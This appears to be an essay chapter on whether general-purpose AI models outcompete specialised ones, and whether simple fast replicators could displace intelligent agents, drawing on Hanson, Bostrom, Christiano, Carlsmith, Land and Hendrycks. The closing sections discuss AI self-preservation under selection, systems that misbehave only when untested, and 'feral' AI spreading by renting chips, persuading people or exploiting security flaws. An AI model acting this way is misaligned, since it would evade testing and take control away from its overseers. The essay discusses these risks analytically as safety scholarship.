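Some past cases suggest that general-purpose AI systems can take over the work of specialised ones. In 2023 Bloomberg built a language model using a large archive of financial documents. Later that year Xianzhi Li and colleagues found that GPT-4, which had no special training in finance, beat it on most of the tests they compared. GPT-4 cost far more to train, so the result doesn't show that a general-purpose model would win on an equal budget, but competitors in the market don't have equal budgets. In 2024 Google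 DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two systems built for mathematics. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took days. A year later, a version of its general-purpose model Gemini reached gold-medal standard in the normal time, working from the problems in plain English.

However, that version of Gemini had extra practice on mathematics and a collection of good solutions to learn from. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that models acquire most skills this way, getting good at what they can practise. One supplier of training exercises describes an engineer spending a week on each exercise to fix a single weakness in a leading model. Programming came first because the internet holds huge numbers of actual programs, whereas for most other jobs it holds only descriptions and advice.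 Reed suggests that learning to negotiate from those is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games.

Reed also doubts that companies can simulate the missing practice. Their automatic graders may reward the wrong thing, and Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that graders accept on one well-known programming test. Companies may also be unable to learn what customers want until someone offers them a product. If so, general models will displace specialists one field at a time, by working in each field and learning from the results. Whoever owns good records of a trade will be able to charge for them.

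### Specialised training, instructions and parts

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "specialised" to describe both systems with specialised training and general models with specialised instructions. AlphaFold was trained on known protein structures, and no change of instructions would enable it to write a letter. A customer-service agent is usually a general model given a page of text about a company's products, and a different page would turn it into a tutor. Such an agent behaves like a specialist, but its success is poor evidence that specialised intelligence is outcompeting general intelligence.

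A model can also have specialised parts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, contains 671 billion adjustable numbers but uses only about 37 billion for each fragment of text, because a router sends the fragment to a few of the model's sub-networks. Goldfeder and colleagues take designs like this as an admission that a broad system needs specialised parts. However, the sub-networks rarely correspond to professions. When the French company Mistral examined one of its models in 2024, it found no obvious division by subject, and the router seemed to respond more to grammar and layout. The customer also still buys one general system. The router mainly weakens the argument against general systems based on running costs, since a model no longer has to use all its knowledge to answer every question.

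### Results by late 2026

General models have improved fastest on tests with clear right answers. According to Latent Space, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Latent Space also reports a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. This test comes close to LeCun's standard for intelligence, which The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports as solving new problems without prior training. GPT-6 Astra also got a perfect score on a test of hacking skill, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model fills in forms, updates customer records and tests websites. OpenAI says it scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, compared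 with 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for an earlier model.

Good test scores don't guarantee that a model can do a job. Reed points out that models could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to practising law. This gap leaves work for human lawyers, but it doesn't show that a specialised AI would do any better than a general-purpose one.

Specialised systems do best on non-text data that a person could not take in. In a 2020 contest, AlphaFold predicted protein shapes with a median score of 92.4 out of 100, which is close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. In 2025, the US National Hurricane Center began using Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which was among the most accurate that season at predicting the paths of Atlantic storms.

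The hurricane model was competing with physics-based models and human forecasters, and AlphaFold with other protein software, so neither result shows a specialist beating a general model at a job both could attempt. A general model can also use a specialist as a tool, for example by sending AlphaFold a protein and then reasoning about the predicted shape. The specialist is still needed because nothing else does its job as well, but the general model controls when it is used. AlphaFold has also become broader, and its 2024 version can predict how proteins fit together with DNA and drug molecules.

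The more immediate threat to the strongest general models may come from cheaper ones. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July 2024 at less than a twentieth of the price of the larger GPT-4o. The small model scored 82 per cent on a widely used test of general knowledge, compared with 89 for GPT-4o. Small models like this are still general, though less capable, so their success would be due to their lower price and not to specialisation.

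Whether such a model wins depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a cheap model charges 2 cents per task and gets 60 per cent right, while an expensive one charges $1 and gets 90 per cent right. If each unnoticed mistake costs the buyer *L* dollars, the totals per task are:

Cheap: 0.02 + 0.4*L*

Expensive: 1 + 0.1*L*

The cheap model is the better buy when *L* is below about $3.27, which includes sorting email but excludes most legal advice. If the buyer can spot mistakes for free, it is better to try the cheap model first and send only its failures to the expensive one, at an average cost of 42 cents per task. The more intelligent model may therefore be worth paying for on only a minority of tasks, even when it is better at all of them.

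### What people use

Market figures for AI go out of date quickly, and the most detailed ones come from companies with an interest in them. The investment firm Menlo Ventures (2025), in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, estimated that businesses spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, including about $19 billion on applications. Of the application spending, $3.5 billion (18 per cent) went to products for a single industry, such as health care, $7.3 billion to products for a single department, mostly programming tools, and $8.4 billion to general assistants. Products for a single industry or department therefore received more than half of the spending on applications.

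Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated that 88 per cent of what businesses paid for direct access to language models went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of which sell general-purpose models. Many of the specialised products consist of a general-purpose model with added instructions, data and software, so specialised products and general-purpose models were doing well at the same time.

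Price affected which models people used less than the cost example might suggest. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models, analysed 100 trillion fragments of text for its *State of AI* (2025). A model 10 per cent cheaper than another was used only about 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more. Among models that anyone can download, the smallest were losing share. However, OpenRouter's customers are largely programmers, who may care more about quality than most buyers do.

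Counts of users heavily favour general-purpose systems. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, while Google DeepMind put the number of researchers who had ever used AlphaFold at around 3 million. User counts are a poor measure of value, since one protein structure might lead to a new drug, and they leave out specialised systems that people use without noticing. Meta, for example, earned about $160 billion from advertising in 2024, and it chose which advertisements to show largely with models it had trained for that purpose. Nobody can say how much of that revenue was due to the models rather than to the size of Meta's audience, but specialised AI was clearly still commercially viable.

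### A market of agents with a generalist in it

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) tested the question in a small artificial market. Its agents are copies of one language model with different instructions. At each step of a task, every agent that judges its skills relevant enters its bid. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The agent that takes the last step collects a reward if the answer is correct.

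Suppose a searcher bids 2, a reader bids 3 and an answerer bids 5, and a correct answer earns 10. The searcher pays 2 to the house and gets 3 from the reader, for a profit of 1. The reader pays 3 and gets 5 from the answerer, for a profit of 2. The answerer pays 5 and earns 10, for a profit of 5. Money therefore flows back to agents whose work others can build on, without a manager allocating it. Agents also pay rent, and those that run out of money disappear. The richest agents produce slightly altered copies of themselves, and failed agents may return with corrected instructions. An agent's bid never changes, and each newcomer bids slightly more than its current rivals so that it gets at least one trial.

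One test used questions about company accounts, which call for four tools, including one for searching official filings. Each specialist agent could use only one tool. The team then added a generalist that could use all four, to see whether it would take over. The generalists multiplied briefly around the 11th and 12th of 30 training tasks, then fell to a single agent, while the specialists in official filings and web search grew to between five and eight agents each.

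Qi and colleagues explain this by comparing how the instructions evolved. The filings specialist's instructions came to focus on a few errors that matter in filings, such as confusing a company's total with the figure for one division. The generalist's became a long list of sensible cautions about everything. A specialist was therefore more likely to be the best agent for a given step.

This is evidence only about instructions, because the generalist and the specialists had the same underlying model. The experiment could not show whether a model with broad training loses to one with narrow training, and one general model did every job in the market. The bidding rule also makes the result harder to interpret. A new specialist can take work from the generalist just by being new, and keeps it until the specialist's money runs out. The generalist's own offspring had the same advantage, so the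 rule doesn't obviously favour specialists, but it does make the number of agents only a rough guide to their quality.

The market's overall results are less impressive than they first look. These are the scores on the accounting questions:

| Version | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all four tools, no market | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Full market | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Market without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
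| Market without copies of rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Market without replacements for failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

The test had only 20 questions, each worth 5 points, and the full market's average lead over the single agent was one and a half questions. On school competition mathematics, the market averaged 43.9 per cent, below the 51.9 per cent scored by a single unrestricted agent. The paper's headline comparison instead uses the market's best result, 57.0 per cent. The market was at a disadvantage in mathematics because its agents could write only short passages.

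In another test, on scientific research questions, one of the agents became less specialised. The market began with separate agents for recalling the literature, planning, carrying out each step and checking it. During 40 training tasks, the instructions of the agent that carried out the steps grew to include much of the checker's job, such as confirming that there were enough equations to find every unknown and putting the answer back into the original equations. It picked up these habits mostly on physics questions and later used them on biology and chemistry questions. On a question about purifying proteins, a planner, this agent and a final answerer earned full marks in three steps, while the checkers were still available but did not bid. However, the market did not get much quicker overall. Of the ten successful attempts that Qi and colleagues list, the first five took 5.0 steps on average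 and the last five took 4.8.

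## Whether simpler, faster-growing replicators could displace intelligent ones

Some writers worry that if agents copied themselves for thousands or millions of years without oversight, simpler replicators might displace intelligent ones. Thinking, caution and enjoyment all use resources that a simpler replicator could use to make more copies of itself, and multiplying even slightly faster might be enough for it to win. Today, people decide which AI systems to copy and can judge the results within months. Nobody can observe the longer, unsupervised contest, so the arguments about it rest on models and a few small-scale examples.

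### How a small difference in growth adds up

When two populations grow exponentially, the ratio between their numbers changes over *t* years by a factor of:

e^(Δ*r* × *t*)

Here Δ*r* is the difference between their yearly growth rates. A type that starts at a millionth of its rival's numbers and grows 1 percentage point a year faster draws level after ln(1,000,000)/0.01, or about 1,380 years. After another 1,380 years it outnumbers its rival a million to one. Starting at a billionth would add only about 690 years to the time it takes to draw level. If the type starts at a millionth but grows only 0.1 points faster, it draws level after about 13,800 years, which is still short compared with the age of our species.

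The calculation assumes that both growth rates stay constant, that neither type interferes with the other, and that resources never run out. But if humanity's energy use, now about 20 trillion watts, grew by 2 per cent a year, it would equal the Sun's entire output in about 1,500 years. After that, a population could keep growing only by spreading to other stars. Because nothing travels faster than light, the volume it can reach grows no faster than the cube of time. A civilisation that has expanded at a steady speed for 1,000 years therefore adds about 0.3 per cent a year, and one that has done so for 10,000 years adds 0.03 per cent. Neither could sustain a growth advantage of one percentage point.

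But limited resources don't always protect the slower-growing type. If fresh broth keeps flowing into a full flask and washing out bacteria at random, the total number stays the same, but a strain that divides faster still replaces a slower one. The slower type is safe only if it can keep the resources it already has.

### Hanson's race between the stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a race to colonise unclaimed places. Colonists launch "seeds", which land at stars or other "oases", build up a colony and launch more seeds. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis. In the model, colonists want different things, and the process runs long enough for those differences to matter. The colonists at the frontier are eventually those who can sustain the highest average speed, whatever the first colonists cared about.

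That average includes the time a colony spends at each stop. If a seed flies a distance *x* at speed *v*, and the colony waits *s* years before launching the next seeds, the frontier moves at:

*x*/(*s* + *x*/*v*)

If colonists fly 100 light-years at a time at half the speed of light, those who wait 10 years at each stop average 48 per cent of the speed of light, and those who wait 100 years, perhaps to build somewhere worth living, average 33 per cent. If both groups set out from the same place, the faster group takes every good oasis before the slower group arrives.

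Hanson concludes that, on average, only one of all the seeds launched from a frontier oasis survives to colonise another. If more survived, some colonists could launch fewer seeds sooner, still avoid dying out, and pull ahead. A colony therefore uses almost everything it produces to replace seeds lost in flight. Because losses are so high, tougher seeds are extremely valuable. If each light-year carries a constant risk, halving that risk raises the chance of survival to its square root, for example from one in a trillion to one in a million, so a million tougher seeds would be expected to produce as many arrivals as a trillion ordinary ones.

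Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Colonists would use whatever supports fast growth and skip slower projects, such as collecting most of a star's light. Those who fell behind would hurry to catch up instead of settling down.

But the colonists in this model are intelligent. They choose how long to stay, how fast to fly and where to land, taking into account what they expect others to do. Competition selects for impatience rather than simplicity, so patient colonists lose to equally intelligent but impatient ones. The model also assumes that technology has stopped improving, which removes one of the main reasons to think harder. Hanson says it leaves out coordination between colonies and largely ignores slower waves of colonists who want different things. A second wave moving at 79 per cent of the speed of the first would reach about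 half the volume of space (0.79³ ≈ 0.49) and could use what the first wave left.

The effect of patience also depends on how often colonists have to stop. If a patient and an impatient civilisation start at the same time, a distance *D* apart, and neither can take what the other has settled, the impatient one eventually confines the patient one to a sphere of radius *kD*/(1 − *k*²), where *k* is the slower speed divided by the faster one. With flights of 100 light-years, *k* is 0.7 and the radius is about 1.4*D*. With flights of 10,000 light-years, the patient civilisation's extra 90 years at each stop hardly slow it down, and the radius is about 111*D*.

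Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated in 2013 that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every galaxy within reach. If they are right, colonists might need very few stops. A civilisation that wanted to fill the stars with happy lives could also claim the territory first and build there afterwards.

### Traits that competition might remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom considered which human traits would survive if minds could copy and edit themselves. People may have evolved a taste for humour, art and play partly because these are hard-to-fake signs of health and talent. Minds that could inspect one another directly would not need such displays. The most successful minds might then do nothing but work, and gradually displace those that also enjoyed themselves.

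An investor who pays for leisure out of each year's return has the same problem. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, someone who reinvests everything grows their capital at 5 per cent, while someone who spends a tenth of the return grows it at 4.5 per cent. Starting with equal capital, the first investor would have 1,000 times as much as the second after about 1,380 years.

Bostrom also imagined minds that hand over one mental task after another to specialised modules, because the modules do each task more efficiently. The result might eventually be a hugely productive economy with nobody conscious in it. General intelligence would survive in that case, since the system as a whole could still solve new problems.

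Selection would tend to preserve intelligence, like leisure, only as far as it improved an agent's chances. *Myotragus*, for example, evolved a smaller brain on islands where it was safe. How much intelligence remained would depend on how difficult the agent's surroundings still were.

### Copying the rival's strategy

A more intelligent agent can copy whatever its simpler rival does. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano called a version of this idea the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win in games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any move and then use the same method, so both would win, which is impossible.

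Christiano applied the idea to people competing with AI systems with different goals. If people control 99 per cent of all resources and one such system controls 1 per cent, people could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the system has, and each group could copy the system's strategy. On average, people would keep 99 per cent of the total. The argument requires people to have AI that pursues their goals as effectively as the rival system pursues its own, which is one reason Christiano wanted researchers to work out how to build such AI.

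An intelligent agent can't keep up with a simpler rival by copying its strategy if the agent has to carry something the rival can leave out. A single delay puts the agent behind by a fixed factor. If everyone grows at 5 per cent a year, pausing for 20 years to think leaves it behind by a factor of 2.7. A permanent burden puts it further behind every year. If maintaining a mind slows growth by 0.1 percentage points, the agent is behind by a factor of 2.7 after 1,000 years, 7.4 after 2,000 and a million after 13,800. It could reduce this burden by sending out simple machines and keeping its thinking in a few central places, although distant machines would then have to wait for instructions.

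An agent's goals can also stop it from matching a faster-spreading rival. In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that a civilisation that wants happy lives and one that wants paperclips could follow the same plan until the end, because both need resources first. The plan doesn't suit what he calls "locust-like" values, which favour spreading and consuming as fast as possible for its own sake. Agents with these values might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else couldn't copy them without giving that up.

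Carlsmith lists other possible handicaps. A good agent may refuse to lie or steal, may have fragile humans to protect, and may spend time checking whether its plans cause suffering. Some rivals may not care whether their descendants share their values, which saves them the effort of ensuring it. These handicaps come from an agent's values rather than its intelligence. Carlsmith's locusts have to build spaceships and outwit opponents, and Carlsmith expects them to keep trying to become more intelligent. When an audience member suggested that a superintelligence could simply release a mindless blight in each galaxy, Carlsmith agreed that this was possible but thought a blight would struggle against opponents who kept setting it new problems.

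### When an agreement can stop a race

Competitors could agree to end races that leave them all worse off. Suppose two civilisations reach a region with 200 units of energy, and each one that races for it burns 90 units. If neither races, they get 100 each. If only one races, it ends up with 110 and the other gets nothing. If both race, they end up with 10 each. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, but a binding agreement not to race would leave each with 90 more units than if both raced.

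Locusts would gain nothing from saving those 90 units, so Carlsmith concludes that nobody could make such a deal with them. That seems slightly too strong, since even a locust might accept a guaranteed half of the region over a war it could lose. The locust would still burn its half, so an agreement could protect other civilisations' territory but not all of the resources.

*Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) argues that the mix of personalities among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a group, but little in nature coordinates on a larger scale. Intelligence makes larger agreements possible because it lets agents foresee a ruinous race and work out how to detect cheating. Timing also matters because colonists who are light-years apart and moving quickly can't easily negotiate or check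 what the others are doing.

### Policing fast replicators

An intelligent population could also destroy fast replicators before they became numerous. To stop a type that grows 1 percentage point a year faster from gaining on it, the population has to destroy a share of that type each year that is about 1 percentage point larger than the share of its own members it loses. That extra 1 per cent is one fast replicator a year for every 100 million intelligent ones when the fast type is a millionth as common, and one for every 100 when the two are equally common.

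Intelligent replicators must find simpler, faster-growing ones early to avoid being displaced. A type that doubles every day relative to its rival needs only 20 days to grow from a millionth of the rival's numbers to equal them. Computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have shown something close to this. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer, only 376 bytes long, initially doubled its numbers every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, too fast for any human to respond, it had infected more than 90 per cent of the computers it could attack, at least 75,000 machines.

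Even so, Slammer didn't take over. It began to run short of network capacity within minutes, and because it couldn't adapt to new defences, engineers were then able to block its traffic and repair the machines. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had known how to fix for six months, so it succeeded because of poor preparation as well as speed.

Distance would make policing much harder in space. An observer who spots a dangerous replicator 1,000 light-years away sees it as it was 1,000 years ago, and a ship travelling at half the speed of light needs another 2,000 years to reach it. Defenders would therefore have to be nearby already. How many they would need depends on whether defending a star is easier than attacking one, which nobody knows. One reader of Carlsmith's talk guessed that the chance of defence having the advantage was about 80 per cent, and concluded that uncontrolled locusts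 would destroy about 20 per cent of the future's value on average.

A civilisation could instead try to stop dangerous replicators from arising in its own territory. Suppose it sends self-copying machines to 100 billion stars, and each copying has a one in a million chance of producing a machine that loses something that slowed it down and so spreads faster. The civilisation should expect about 100,000 such machines. If error-checking reduced the chance to one in 10^20, the chance of getting even one would be about one in a billion. But error-checking wouldn't prevent deliberate changes. A machine that can reconsider its goals may decide to alter them, so a civilisation might be safer with simple machines on its frontier than with intelligent ones.

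Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require substantial control over competition, at least to stop locusts from growing powerful. But he finds the necessary control frightening, because a government able to prevent anyone from creating a dangerous replicator could also prevent reform, or be wrong. Controls would also do little against locusts that had developed elsewhere. Carlsmith concedes that a civilisation could lose if it met a fully developed locust, but guesses that life is rare enough for such a meeting never to happen.

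### Land's case that competition favours intelligence

The philosopher Nick Land expects competition to favour intelligence itself. He starts from Omohundro drives, which are aims such as self-preservation, efficiency and getting resources that help with almost any other goal. Land, quoted in Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys*, claims that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", whereas most writers treat them only as means. He thinks everything we value for its own sake began as something useful for survival. He therefore expects a mind devoted to improving its own intelligence to outcompete one held back by any other goal.

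This contradicts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay influenced by Land, grants that a highly intelligent agent whose goal is to make paperclips could exist but argues that it would be unlikely to win. As its understanding of physics changed, the paperclip maker would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip, and it would have to resist improvements that might weaken its interest in them. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would have neither problem. The essay also argues that a paperclip maker that defeated all its rivals would still need intelligence to keep control, because it would have to repair itself, monitor its descendants and prepare for new threats.

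The argument is a good reason to think that a conqueror would need to stay intelligent, but not that it would have to value intelligence for its own sake. Keeping track of paperclips seems a small burden for a mind that can take over a galaxy. Valuing thought for its own sake could also be a burden, because an agent that thought only when it was useful would have an advantage over one that could not stop thinking.

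Critics of Land add that thinking uses energy, so selection should remove any thinking that doesn't bring enough benefit to make up for it. Greater intelligence has been an advantage so far partly because it opened up new energy sources, such as coal and uranium. If agents eventually discover every useful energy source and technology, extra intelligence may bring no further benefit, and the simplest machine that can copy itself and consume what is left might win. Land's defenders answer that rivals would still have to outmanoeuvre each other. They expect the winning side to use simple machines for routine work and very intelligent ones for planning.

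A commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* objected that ants do extremely well without much intelligence, even though natural selection improves them slowly. Small programs that copied themselves using very few resources and took useful parts from one another could adapt much faster than ants. They might beat very intelligent agents by being quick, numerous and varied. The essay's author replied that ants aren't competing with humans for control, and that humans could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. This reply is probably right about ants but less convincing for bacteria, which have often evolved resistance to new antibiotics.

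Land and Hanson reach different results largely because they make different assumptions about the future. If new problems keep appearing, the ability to solve them should stay valuable. If technology has stopped improving and rivals rarely fight, speed matters more. Competition might also produce no single winner, because success can depend on the environment. Carlsmith points out that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

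### Whether AI evolves like a wild or a domesticated animal

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that the conditions for natural selection among AI systems already exist. AI systems vary, new ones inherit features from earlier ones, and companies make more of those that succeed. Competition also pushes companies and armies to give their systems more freedom and less supervision. Hendrycks expects these pressures to favour systems that are good at gaining influence and protecting themselves, even if nobody wants those traits.

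Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that AI systems are selected more like domestic animals than wild ones. Wild animals compete to reproduce, which tends to make them selfish, although they can evolve to help relatives or partners who return the favour. People choose which AI systems to copy, as breeders choose which dogs to mate, and can favour obedience and a lack of aggression. Boudry and Friederich think even a ruthless market might not produce selfish machines.

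However, people sometimes breed for aggression. They have bred dogs to fight, and an army might want an aggressive AI. People can also select for traits unintentionally. Rice farmers pull up the weeds they recognise, so some kinds of barnyard grass have evolved to look like young rice. If developers reject AI systems that visibly misbehave in tests, they could similarly favour some that misbehave only when nobody is testing them. Developers have an advantage over rice farmers because they can examine a system's inner workings and change how they test it, but only if they suspect a problem.

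Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could seriously endanger human societies if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision. Selection would then favor traits that produced more copies, as it does in the wild.

Feral AI might not be the most intelligent kind of AI. A small program that runs on any laptop could copy itself to hundreds of millions of machines, whereas a model that needs a rack of specialised chips could run in far fewer places, and the chips' owners would be more likely to notice the missing computing power. But a more intelligent system could earn money to rent chips, persuade people to run it, or find security flaws that a simpler program would miss. Selection would favour the larger system only if its intelligence increased the number of copies it could make by more than its size reduced that number.
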